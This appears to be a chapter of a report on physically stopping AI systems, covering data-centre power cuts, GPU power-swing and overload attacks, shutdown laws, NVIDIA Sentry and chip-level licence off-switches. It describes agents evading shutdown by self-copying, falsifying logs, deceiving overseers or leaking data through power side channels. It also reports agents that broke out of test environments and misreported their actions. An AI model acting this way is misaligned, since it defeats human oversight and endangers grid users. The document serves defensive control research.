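Simple protections stop machines needlessly. If each of two channels causes a false trip once in ten years, and either can stop the machine, the machine stops needlessly about once in five years. Lampe and Gold add that engineers often design physical controls for one situation, so they scale poorly. A company can copy a software check to a thousand machines almost for free, but someone has to fit and test a cut-out on each machine.

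These devices also wear out or are used up. A contactor's contacts burn a little each time they interrupt a heavy current, and a relief valve may leak after it has opened. A trip that stays open until a person resets it limits this wear, because software cannot make the device operate repeatedly.

Hidden failures build up if nobody tests the device. With the same failure rate and the same 5% of common-cause failures, two channels tested once in ten years would fail on about 0.0045 of demands, slightly worse than a single channel tested every year. Technicians can test a relief valve on a bench, but testing a fuse or a rupture disc to its limit destroys it, so manufacturers test samples and assume the rest of the batch is the same. Donnell writes that no number of destructive tests could cover every possible accident, so Sandia relies on strict control of design and manufacture.

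A fixed limit cannot adapt to what the machine is doing. The Therac-25 needed far more beam current for X-rays than for electrons, so a fuse that allowed X-ray treatment would also have allowed a massive overdose in electron mode. A circuit breaker in a data centre likewise trips at the same current whether the computers behind it are doing useful or harmful work. Apple's microphone disconnect avoids this problem because a closed lid calls for the same response whatever the laptop is doing.

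## Cutting power to a data centre

To stop a particular AI system by cutting its power, someone has to decide to do so and then open the right switches. That is harder in a data centre than in most factories, because engineers build data centres to keep running when the power fails.

### From the grid to the chip

Electricity arrives from the utility at high voltage, and transformers lower the voltage. Switchgear, a set of large circuit breakers, divides the power between the building's circuits. An automatic transfer switch chooses between the utility and the backup generators. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries take over immediately if its input fails. Power distribution units carry the power to the racks, where each server's power supply converts it to direct current. Regulators on the circuit board then lower the voltage again for the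 chips.

Sites differ, but a large one usually has several ways to disconnect each stage:

| Stage | By hand | Hard-wired | Over a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility feed | Utility staff open a switch | Protective relays trip a breaker | The utility's control room opens a breaker |
| Switchgear | Staff open the breakers | Relays or an emergency button trip them | Often possible |
| Generators | Staff stop the engine or shut off the fuel | Emergency-stop button | Often possible |
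| UPS and batteries | Staff open the output and battery breakers | Emergency power-off input | Usually monitoring, sometimes shutdown |
| Distribution units | Staff open the breakers | An emergency circuit trips the main breaker | Mostly monitoring |
| Rack power strips | Staff unplug the servers | Rare | Many models can switch single outlets |
| Server power supplies | Staff pull out the cords | Rare | The management controller turns the server off |

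The network controls can turn off a thousand servers with one command, but they depend on software that an agent may be able to reach. In 2022 the security company Armis reported flaws in a widely used family of UPS units that let an attacker take control of them remotely. A year later another company, Trellix, reported flaws in a networked power strip and in software for managing data-centre power. An attacker could use such flaws to cut the power, and a compromised device cannot be relied on to carry out a shutdown order.

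Staff can open a breaker by hand, without a network. However, a fault inside a large breaker can cause an explosive electric arc, so many sites prefer to operate large breakers from a distance. A button with its own wiring to the breaker allows this without adding a computer. Some breakers also have electronic trip limits, and the 2023 edition of the US electrical code has rules for limits that staff can adjust over a network. A designer should check these limits as carefully as the settings of any other interlock.

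Large data centres usually duplicate the whole power path so that two independent feeds supply the important equipment (Ji, Pan and Xu, *Bit2Watt*, 2026). Opening the breakers on one feed leaves the servers running on the other.

### Emergency power-off circuits

An emergency power-off circuit lets one person disconnect a whole computer room. Usually a button near the exit is wired to the breakers or contactors that supply the room. Pressing it removes the power at once, as in a category 0 stop. The circuit must cut the UPS output, because the batteries take over if only the input is cut.

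Many of these circuits use a shunt trip, a coil that opens the breaker when it receives current. If a wire breaks or the coil's supply fails, the button does nothing. The de-energise-to-trip alternative is an undervoltage release, which opens the breaker when it loses power, so a loose wire can shut down the room. Owners have good reason to fear outages. *Ohm's Law in Data Centers* (Islam and Ren, 2018) mentions one in 2016 that cost Delta Air Lines more than $150 million.

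The US rules are in Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, a model code that most states adopt in some form. The article gives designers more freedom in wiring a computer room if they meet certain conditions. Two of these are a means of disconnecting all the electronic equipment in the room, or in a marked zone of it, and a means of disconnecting the room's dedicated cooling. Authorised staff and firefighters must be able to reach the controls easily in a fire. The disconnect must also separate the UPS batteries from the equipment they supply.

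Article 645 is optional, though. A designer who follows the code's ordinary wiring rules does not need this disconnect. The article also lets sites omit the remote controls if they must run continuously for reasons such as public safety, national security or business continuity. Such a site needs an approved procedure for removing power, qualified staff available at all times to advise firefighters, and suitable fire protection. A US data centre may therefore lawfully have no button that turns off a whole room. Where the buttons do exist, a large site has many rooms and may have no plan for pressing all the buttons at once.

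The code's rules are mainly meant to protect against fire. As with emergency stops on machines, a button can meet the rules and still send its signal through a computer, so an engineer has to trace its wires to the breaker. Generators need the same check. The code requires larger ones to have an emergency stop outside the generator room, and the engine must stay off until someone resets it mechanically. If the stop circuit is hard-wired, software cannot restart a generator that a person has stopped with it.

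### Why cutting off the grid may not be enough

Suppose a site has a UPS with batteries that last five minutes, generators that start within one minute, and fuel for two days. If the utility disconnects the site, the servers keep running for two days, or longer if more fuel is delivered. If someone also stops the generators, the servers run for another five minutes on the batteries. Opening the breakers between the UPS and the servers stops the servers immediately, even if the grid and generators are still supplying power.

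*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, describes two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. In the summer of 2025, a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, and the data centres it served ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's newsletter article *Data Centers and Outages*. The government sometimes relies on this ability. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports that officials wanted East Coast sites to switch to their generators and free grid power for air conditioning.

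Sudden disconnection can also affect everyone else on the grid. Power stations have to match demand constantly, so when a large load disappears they briefly produce too much. In July 2024, a fault in northern Virginia removed about 1,500 megawatts of load at once, according to The Next Web's *A cloud tenant could rattle the power grid* (2026). Regulators said there was no crisis but set up a task force. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) describes a loss of more than 3,000 megawatts of data-centre demand in the same state. Shutting down a site in stages could avoid much of this risk, if there is time.

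### Bit2Watt

Software can also disturb the supply by changing how much power its own computer uses. Large AI training runs do this unintentionally. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) explains that thousands of processors calculate together, then pause together to move data, so the site's demand jumps every few seconds. In 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA warned that these swings can damage grid equipment if their frequency matches one of the grid's natural frequencies.

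Bit2Watt, which Ji and colleagues at Zhejiang University described in July 2026, would do this deliberately and much faster. The attacker is an ordinary customer who rents GPUs and has no special rights. A GPU needs far more power when it is busy than when it is idle, so a program that keeps alternating between the two makes the demand swing, in these experiments up to thousands of times a second. Only some of the results come from real equipment:

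| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| The power use of six GPU models swung by 103 to 355 watts per GPU | Measured |
| A cluster of about 100 GPUs drew almost constant power when the supply voltage changed | Measured |
| Voltage ripple inside a UPS rose from 0.45% to 2.82%, above the recommended limit | Measured on an 8-kilowatt test grid with six GPUs |
| 1,000 GPUs made a 1-megawatt local grid unstable | Simulated |
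| A disturbance shut off about 81% of the load on a model of the European grid | Simulated |
| Twice the normal current would trip a protective relay in about two seconds | Calculated from a standard curve |

The constant power draw helps explain the simulated instability. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so if the voltage falls and the power stays the same, the current must rise. The researchers lowered the supply from about 225 volts to 195, and the power changed by only about 1%. At exactly constant power, that drop would raise the current by about 15%. A higher current makes the voltage fall further in the cables and transformers, which raises the current again. An electric heater, by contrast, draws less current when the voltage falls, which helps reduce a disturbance.

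The damping ratio measures how quickly oscillations die away, and a negative ratio means they grow. In the simulated local grid, which got 90% of its power from sources such as solar panels, the ratio fell from 0.46 with 200 manipulated GPUs to −0.27 with 1,000. The simulation assumed that every GPU changed its power draw at exactly the same moment. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet synchronise a real fleet perfectly, but they calculate that small timing errors would weaken the effect only slightly.

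The simulated current also had a distortion of 46.8%, which means that the unwanted frequencies were 46.8% as large as the main one. The paper describes this as nearly half the current doing no useful work, and The Next Web repeats the point. That overstates the effect on total current, because the two parts combine as squares:

total current = √(1² + 0.468²) ≈ 1.10 times the main current

The distortion therefore raises the total current by about a tenth. It can still overheat equipment, because high-frequency current heats cables and components more than the same current at the normal frequency. But a tenth is far less than the doubling in the relay calculation, so most of any such increase would have to come from the GPUs using more power.

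The European result needs even more caution because the initial disturbance affected 2% of the load on the whole network, far more than 1,000 GPUs could draw. The simulated failure then spread as 1,238 transmission lines disconnected. This shows how a large disturbance might spread through that model, but not that a customer with rented GPUs could cause one.

Ji and colleagues conclude that the swings could trip protective equipment and shut down the servers. This is plausible, but they did not report a breaker or relay tripping in their hardware tests. In those tests, the servers' power supplies absorbed much of the fastest fluctuation, and the UPS turned some of the rest into slower disturbances on its input. Ordinary monitoring would probably miss the attack because it averages power over too long a period. Sensors attached to the power lines detected it much better. Batteries, capacitors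 and filters can smooth the demand before it reaches the grid.

### Power attacks in shared data centres

Earlier attacks worked simply by drawing too much power. As Islam and Ren explain, data centre operators commonly promise customers more power than they can supply, because customers rarely all need their full share at once. A site with 100 kilowatts of capacity might house servers that could together draw 120 kilowatts. A malicious customer can wait until the others are busy and then run its own servers at full power. If the overload lasts several minutes, it can trip a breaker.

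The attacker has to know when the others are busy. Islam and Ren found that servers cause small voltage ripples in the shared power lines, and that the ripples grow as the servers use more power. In a prototype data centre, an attacker who measured the ripples could use 64% of the opportunities to cause an overload, and about half of its attempts came at the right time. The researchers counted an overload as a success even if backup equipment would have prevented an outage. Their attacker also owned its servers and could put a small sensor inside one, which goes beyond software control. However, some modern power supplies already contain a similar circuit.

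A company that owns all its servers can limit how much power they use. An agent that controls the servers' software might remove those limits, but the breakers would remain. If they trip, the agent's own computers lose power.

None of these studies shows code preventing a breaker from opening. Bit2Watt and the overload attacks disturb the supply or may cause a trip, and PMFault either crashed a server or damaged its processor. The closest real case is the Polish attack that disabled protective relays, but staff can usually still open a breaker by hand when its relay isn't working. Causing a blackout would do little to help an agent keep running, but it would seriously endanger other customers in the building, and perhaps people on the same local grid.

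### The Brown University ladder

If the breakers will open, the remaining problem is getting someone to open them in time. Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system in six steps, from the most precise to the most disruptive:

| Step | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer or the company using it | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
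| 2 | Disconnect it from the network and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Network and data-centre companies | They miss a connection, or the legal powers prove inadequate |
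| 6 | Cut off the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

The white paper focuses on a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware, because in an extreme emergency officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. In its main example, a company licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals, and demands payments that it calls consulting fees. The developer has no control over the adapted version, and the company running it suspects nothing because the agent supplies false logs.

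Colgan and colleagues conclude that in such a case neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that the laws governing the grid do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. Lawmakers did not foresee a building whose computers could, without human direction, harm people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually obtain a court order, but the agent could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime. According to the white paper, if the companies involved will not act voluntarily, the courts are the realistic route and a grid cut is "at best a weak backstop".

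A utility can cut only the supply to the site, while the data centre's operator can open breakers downstream of the batteries and generators. An order to the operator is therefore likely to be more effective than one to the utility, provided the operator obeys.

Colgan and colleagues also warn against treating the failures of the earlier steps as independent, because an agent could be the common cause of several. It could deceive or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, falsify the monitoring to hide a problem, or compromise the systems that carry the order. Stuxnet set a precedent for falsified monitoring by replaying recorded readings, though human programmers had prepared that attack in advance.

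Some of these weaknesses have simple remedies. An electricity meter outside the site's network can show whether the power has gone off, even if the servers' logs are false. The operator and the authorities can agree on a way to confirm orders without using the site's own email or telephones. Staff can practise opening the breakers by hand. None of these measures helps people decide whether an AI system has become dangerous. The meter, for example, shows how much power a building uses but not what its computers are doing.

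### Levels of intervention and proposed laws

The most suitable switch depends on the incident. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes possible interventions at several levels, from the chips and the building up to networks and software. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organisation that can operate the switch, which may not be the AI's developer. Interventions at each level can be narrow or broad. At the infrastructure level, for example, an operator could disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

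Blocking one customer's access may be enough if a person is misusing a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several broader actions by different companies. Whoever gives the order must first know where the incident comes from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who can take that action, and how to confirm that it worked. CSET's approach favours the narrowest effective action, which limits the harm to other customers, but narrow actions often depend on software the agent may control.

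Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with an AI monitor that watches other AI systems. Such a monitor could act much faster than a court or a person at a breaker, but it is software, so it does not replace a hard-wired disconnect.

The main federal proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced on 23 July 2026. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train. If the operator offers the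 system to others, the bill applies only if the operator also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would report incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

At the end of November the bill was still in a House committee, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. It might therefore not have applied to the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began in a test of an unreleased model. In September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that the Senate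 had no timetable for voting on Kennedy's proposal or two other AI bills.

California does not yet legally require emergency shutoff mechanisms for AI models, but it is working on recommendations. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that revived a kill-switch idea from a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms for the most advanced models (Mills, 2026, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*).

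A law could require a kill switch without requiring a physical one. DW reports that under Lieu's proposal a company would disable or throttle technical processes. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to stop it. A stronger rule could require operators to show that they can disconnect the servers from both feeds and all backup power without using the servers' own software, and to test this regularly.

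### Copies on other machines

Even a switch that works perfectly will not stop a copy of the AI running in another building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so Colgan and colleagues expect the places that could host a copy to be smaller, more numerous and harder to find than the place where the model was trained. They conclude that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

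If a model's files take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second could transfer them in about 13 minutes. A court order would almost certainly take longer. Disconnecting the network early is therefore at least as important as cutting the power, and it interrupts less of the site's other work if staff can isolate only the suspect machines.

Some signals can still get out after the network is cut. Ji and colleagues used changes in a GPU's power use to send a 50-bit message to a nearby antenna without an error, at about 100 bits a second. A short password could get out this way if someone had placed a receiver nearby, but copying the same model at that speed would take about 2,500 years.

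Ordinary backup systems can start a second copy of the software even if it hasn't escaped the data centre. Companies design important online services to survive the loss of a data centre, and their software may automatically restart the work at another site. A shutdown plan has to disable these backup systems too, or cover every site they use.

The files also remain on the disks after the power goes off, and many servers restart automatically when it returns. Staff who open the breakers should lock them open, as electricians do during repairs, until someone has removed the disks or checked what will start.

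## Watchdogs, guard processors and off-switches in AI chips

Opening a breaker stops a whole room, and a person has to decide to open it. Some engineers want to put a stopping device beside each AI chip or inside it, so that the chip stops automatically when its software breaks a rule or its permission to run expires. Such a device has to check messages or data, so it is more complicated than a breaker and software has more ways to influence it.

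### What a watchdog can detect

The simplest automatic device is a watchdog timer. Suppose the program that controls a pump sends a pulse ten times a second, and the watchdog cuts the pump's power after half a second without one. If the program freezes, the pulses stop and the watchdog shuts off the pump. This is useful because a frozen program cannot report its own failure.

The pulse proves only that the code sending it is still running. If a separate routine sends the pulses, they may continue after the rest of the program has frozen, so careful programmers make the program send each pulse only after its main tasks have finished. Some watchdogs also reject pulses that arrive too early, or require the program to calculate the answer to a question. These measures catch more accidental failures, but a hostile program that runs without faults can send every pulse on time and answer every question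 correctly.

Many small processors have a watchdog on the same chip, and software may be able to lengthen its interval or turn it off. A separate timer with a fixed interval removes that weakness, but it still relies on a signal from the software it monitors. A watchdog gives better protection when it monitors the safety program instead of the agent, because it can then stop the machine if the agent disables that program.

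### Permission from outside the machine

A dead-man switch also depends on a regular signal, but the signal comes from outside the machine. A train driver, for example, may have to keep a pedal pressed, and the brakes come on if the driver collapses. For a computer, the signal could be a message from an authoriser in another building, such as a regulator or the chip's manufacturer.

The controlled software must not be able to forge that message, so the authoriser adds a digital signature made with a private key. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. Software could still record one valid message and present it again every day, much as Stuxnet replayed old sensor readings. To prevent this, the chip sends out a new random number each time, called a challenge or nonce, and accepts only a reply whose signature covers that number.

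Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains that the chip should stop by default instead of waiting for an "off" command, because there is no reliable way to send a command to chips in unknown places that someone has shielded and kept off the internet. This dead-man switch works like a de-energise-to-trip circuit. The chip needs continued permission to keep running, just as the circuit needs current to avoid tripping. Both can also stop a machine that should have kept running if a connection fails.

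O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call this arrangement offline licensing. They suggest that governments and developers might adopt it if the risks from AI justified it, and they list tamper resistance and protecting the owner's privacy among the problems still to solve.

A licence shows only that the authoriser agreed to let the chip run, not that the software on it is harmless. An agent that hides its activity may keep receiving licences, so the authoriser needs an independent way to observe what the chip or the agent is doing.

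### NVIDIA Sentry

On 28 September 2026, NVIDIA announced a product for observing and stopping AI agents. In its launch post, the company wrote that several leading AI developers had recently reported agents breaking out of test environments and reaching systems that should have been off limits (NVIDIA, 2026). Some of the agents had also misreported what they did. NVIDIA blamed a combination of tools, time and ambiguous instructions, not any single new ability.

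The platform has two parts. OpenShell is software that runs on the same processors as the agents and restricts what each agent can access. Sentry runs on a BlueField-4 data processing unit, a separate processor in the server that handles network and storage traffic. NVIDIA calls Sentry a watchdog, but it inspects the agent's activity rather than relying on a pulse from it.

An agent in this design is a program on an ordinary processor that uses an AI model to make its decisions. NVIDIA (2026) explained in October that BlueField-4 sits on the server's only path to the model. Sentry can therefore inspect every request and reply on that path and block those that break its rules. It also inspects the server's memory. In an earlier post about BlueField's security software, NVIDIA says this memory inspection identifies running programs, compares them with an approved list and checks whether they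 are behaving unusually.

NVIDIA says that Sentry can isolate an agent within milliseconds, and that attackers cannot tamper with or bypass the policies BlueField enforces. Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice-president, told reporters that the platform could have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face in July, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* (2026). These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and the claim about Hugging Face, made after the attack, does not show that the platform would stop a new one. Boitano did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic planned to monitor their training runs with it. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) lists Anthropic among more than 100 organisations working with the platform, but notes that Sentry is an optional layer.

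Sentry's position gives it an advantage over a safeguard on the agent's own processor. BlueField has its own processor cores, so an agent that took over the server's operating system would still have to get into a second computer. NVIDIA says of a related BlueField system that customers who rent the servers have no access to its management functions.

However, that second computer also runs software. NVIDIA describes Sentry as a "security software framework", and its gateway is built on Envoy, an open-source program for handling network traffic. Such software needs updates to fix flaws and add rules. NVIDIA also describes sending BlueField's data to GPU systems for analysis and using the results to change BlueField's protections. Anyone assessing Sentry as an interlock would have to check whether the controlled server can use any of these routes to change it, as the main processor could change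 Cisco's boot-checking module.

The memory inspection is less independent than the traffic inspection because the server's own software writes the data that Sentry reads. NVIDIA says software boundaries such as OpenShell's "remain essential", so it presents Sentry as an extra layer.

Blocking the path to the model also affects less than cutting the power. The agent's program can no longer get decisions from the model, but the GPUs running it can keep serving other customers. This is convenient when one agent misbehaves. It would not be enough if the developer needed to stop the model itself, or if the agent already had access to another copy.

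### A guard processor in the data path

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would put a guard much closer to the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), written for the British research funding agency ARIA, sets out the design. It is meant to let AI developers prove to a regulator or a rival country how they have used their chips, without revealing trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne consider companies, states and outside attackers as adversaries, but not an AI agent running on the chip.

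*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an overview of the same proposal, describes an AI chip, its memory and a guard processor inside one tamper-proof enclosure, with the guard between the chip and everything outside it. In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider most robust, which they call an interlock, all data and instructions for the chip have to pass through the guard, so it can block them as well as observe them. The guard does not have to rely on the chip's internal workings, which also makes it easier to adapt to new chips.

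A guard nearer the chip sees more data but has to work faster. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encrypting the data at different places in a system built with NVIDIA's H100 chip. They assume about 75 operations for every byte and compare the total with the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations an H100 can do each second:

| Data the guard encrypts | Bytes per second | Cost as a share of the chip's computing power |
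|---|---|---|
| All traffic to and from the chip's memory | 3,000 billion | 11% |
| Fast links to nearby chips | 900 billion | 3% |
| Connection towards the wider network | 128 billion | 0.5% |

Petrie and Aarne favour the network controller as the quickest place for outside engineers to add a guard, because a data centre can replace that part without redesigning the AI chip. A guard there could monitor less. It could read the chip's memory directly, but they warn that a sophisticated attacker might falsify readings that pass through other components.

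The guard also needs a rule for when to stop the chip. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a limit on the computing that goes into a single model, such as 10²⁶ operations. Chips that train a model exchange results constantly, so each guard has to count the work done on other chips without counting any operation twice. To do this, each guard keeps a separate entry for every chip and passes the whole list along with the data. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends the new result back. A's list then shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, a total of 3,000. If each chip kept only a single running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice.

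A developer might try to get around the limit by stopping a training run and using its results to start a supposedly new one. To slow this down, the guards could hold back unexplained outside data for three months. Petrie and Aarne estimate that reaching 10²⁷ operations through repeated restarts would then take at least 30 months.

This limit suits a treaty on training better than an emergency involving an agent, because the agent's model has already been trained and running it takes far less computing than training it did. A guard could instead try to classify what the chip is doing, but Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that automatic classification would sometimes block permitted work or miss forbidden work.

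The enclosure protects the guard from people with tools. Its walls could contain a fine conducting mesh whose electrical properties change when someone cuts it. If the owner might openly break the rules, the enclosure would respond by permanently disabling the chip, for example by discharging capacitors into it. The enclosure would also have to let out the chip's heat, which can reach 1,200 watts for an NVIDIA B200. Petrie and Aarne concede that national governments can probably defeat the best existing enclosures. Against an agent that cannot touch hardware, security depends instead on whether the agent can access the guard's code and rules.

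Those rules have to be changeable for the guarantees to be flexible. The guard would accept an update only if enough members of a fixed group had signed it. To make owners install updates, the chip could require a regularly renewed licence that specifies the oldest permitted version. Petrie and Aarne consider building in a minimum set of rights that nobody could revoke, which would protect owners from excessive restrictions. But if that part had a security flaw, nobody could repair it without the owners' cooperation.

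FlexHEG is still a proposal. A prototype measures a chip's power use, but it is far from a guard that controls the data path. Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million.

### Firmware licences and the wait for new hardware

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to add a guard to all the leading chips. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Adding the two ranges gives 3.7 to 7.9 years before chips with built-in guards replace those without them. Fitting guards to existing hardware might take two to four years if it went smoothly.

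A firmware-based off-switch could arrive sooner. The manufacturer would release firmware that stops the chip unless it regularly receives a signed licence. Many chips already check the manufacturer's signature before loading firmware, and some also reject older versions, so the owner could not return to firmware without the licence check. Petrie proposed such a design in 2024 as the fastest way to get a hardware-backed off-switch.

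This design depends on security features already in the chip. Petrie warns that a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it at a single point. An agent without physical access would have fewer options. But the off-switch would still be a program, so its protection would depend on correct code and a signature check the agent cannot bypass.

### Thousands of licence checks in one chip

Petrie's later proposal, from September 2025, puts the licence check into fixed circuits and repeats it thousands of times across the chip. Each copy, called a security block, controls a small but necessary part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right. It works as follows:

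1. The block generates a random 128-bit challenge, which the chip sends to the authoriser, probably through its owner.
2. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that challenge and returns it.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has built into the circuit.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
5. Each operation the block carries out reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

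The challenge prevents the reuse of old licences as long as it almost never repeats. Petrie considers a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day for five years, which requires about 3.65 × 10¹² licences. There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible challenges, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is about 10⁻²⁶. Petrie gives 10⁻²⁵, apparently because of an arithmetic slip in the number of licences, but either probability is negligible.

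The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, and at four transistors per gate that is 36,000 transistors. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block. With 10,000 blocks on a chip the size of NVIDIA's H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the calculation is:

40,000 × 10,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5%

The figure is based on a share of the transistors, used as an approximation for a share of the area, which is reasonable for a rough estimate. Petrie acknowledges that fitting thousands of blocks among the chip's other circuits could complicate the layout.

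An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, because a few faulty parts would spoil the chip's calculations. A single lock, by contrast, would fail if the attacker found one way past it. The design works only if all useful work passes through the blocks, so Petrie wants engineers to check the finished layout for any route that avoids them.

Petrie's design is mainly meant to stop a secret, billion-dollar project to unlock stolen or diverted chips, and a more ambitious version is meant to resist a national government. The aim is to prevent unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips. An agent attacking the hardware it runs on is a different threat. It cannot cut into a chip, so much of the design's protection against physical attack is unnecessary. But a design that is good enough if only a few hundred chips escape control may not be good enough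 against an agent that can run on those few hundred.

### How quickly a licence can stop a chip

A licence-based switch stops a chip only when the remaining allowance runs out. Suppose each licence allows 24 million operations and a busy block performs one million an hour. If the authoriser stops renewing licences just after issuing one, the block can keep working for up to 24 hours. At half speed it could work for 48 hours, because the allowance counts operations, not time. Petrie and Aarne point out a similar problem with licences that count clock cycles, since an owner could save up permission by leaving a chip idle. They suggest requiring reports of how much each chip has run.

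Shorter licences would stop the chip sooner, but Petrie suggests licences that last for days so that a network fault does not stop legitimate work. An agent could copy itself elsewhere long before such a licence ran out, so licences of that length are no use as an emergency stop. They are better suited to stolen chips or chips that their owners have moved out of reach.

The embedded switch could still make an emergency power cut more effective. Each block's allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, so a server that restarted automatically after an outage could not use the chip until the authoriser issued new licences. That would solve one problem with opening the breakers, as long as the authoriser did not issue licences automatically.

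### What the devices share with the machine they restrain

The three main designs differ in how far they are separated from the controlled system:

| | Sentry | FlexHEG guard | Embedded off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Announced product | Proposal with a limited prototype | Proposal |
| Location | Separate processor in the same server | Beside the AI chip, or part of it | Throughout the AI chip |
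| Memory | Separate, but it also reads the server's | Separate, but it may also read the chip's | An allowance stored in each block |
| Changes after installation | Software and rules | Updates signed by several parties | None to the main circuit |
| Who gives permission | Whoever sets the rules | Whoever signs updates and licences | Whoever holds the licence keys |

The embedded off-switch gives software the least to rewrite. Its public key and checking circuit are fixed at manufacture, and it keeps the allowance outside the large shared memory that GPUThor disturbed. But its blocks share the AI chip's power supply, and they also share the chip's clock because they are part of its processing pipelines. Researchers have caused faults in trusted code that shared a power supply and clock with an attacker's program.

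Petrie proposes several defences against voltage faults. An attacker would have to affect thousands of circuits, each block could run its check at a random time, and detectors could reset the allowance to zero when the voltage behaved abnormally. The detectors are probably the most valuable defence because they would stop the chip when there were signs of an attack. Engineers would need to test them on a manufactured chip, especially against disturbances that reach many blocks through the shared power supply.

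Petrie and Aarne also want the flexHEG guard to resist voltage faults, but their 25 design requirements don't include a separate power supply. They probably should, at least where the guard has to withstand attacks from software on the chip beside it. Sentry may also need a separate supply, because a processor inside a server may depend on voltage regulators that the server's management controller can adjust.

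Thousands of identical blocks would also share any logical flaw in their design, so Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block, including some with different cryptography and some with none. In one version without cryptography, the authoriser and the block share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence has to reveal 50 that the block chooses at random. After 100 licences, someone who had recorded them all would know at most half the secret, and would have to guess about 25 bits of the next licence. At one guess a second, trying all 2²⁵ combinations would take about a year. This is much weaker than a signature, but it would still work after an unexpected advance in breaking signatures.

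### Backdoors and inspection

A country or company that buys chips with an off-switch has to trust whoever designed the switch. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could hide a backdoor in a guard and use it for sabotage, either by stopping the chips on a signal or by introducing small errors that slow AI development. They compare the second possibility to Stuxnet. O'Gara and colleagues add that governments could use hardware controls for surveillance, and that companies may fear losing trade secrets.

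The proposed way to limit surveillance is for the guard to check the data inside the enclosure and release only a signed statement that the owner has followed the rules. Petrie's off-switch reveals even less, because it sends out random challenges. But these amount to about 10 kilobytes, and the owner of a data centre that allows no outside connection could worry that someone might hide other information among them.

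To guard against backdoors, Petrie and Aarne recommend publishing the guard's design, making guards at several factories, and taking apart a random sample of finished chips. Sampling works well against changes made to only some of the chips. If one chip in 100 had a backdoor, the chance that a sample of 300 included none of them would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the backdoor is in the design, every chip has it, and inspectors will find it only if they recognise it. Petrie and Aarne admit that subtle weaknesses introduced by a state that helped with the design might be very hard to rule out.

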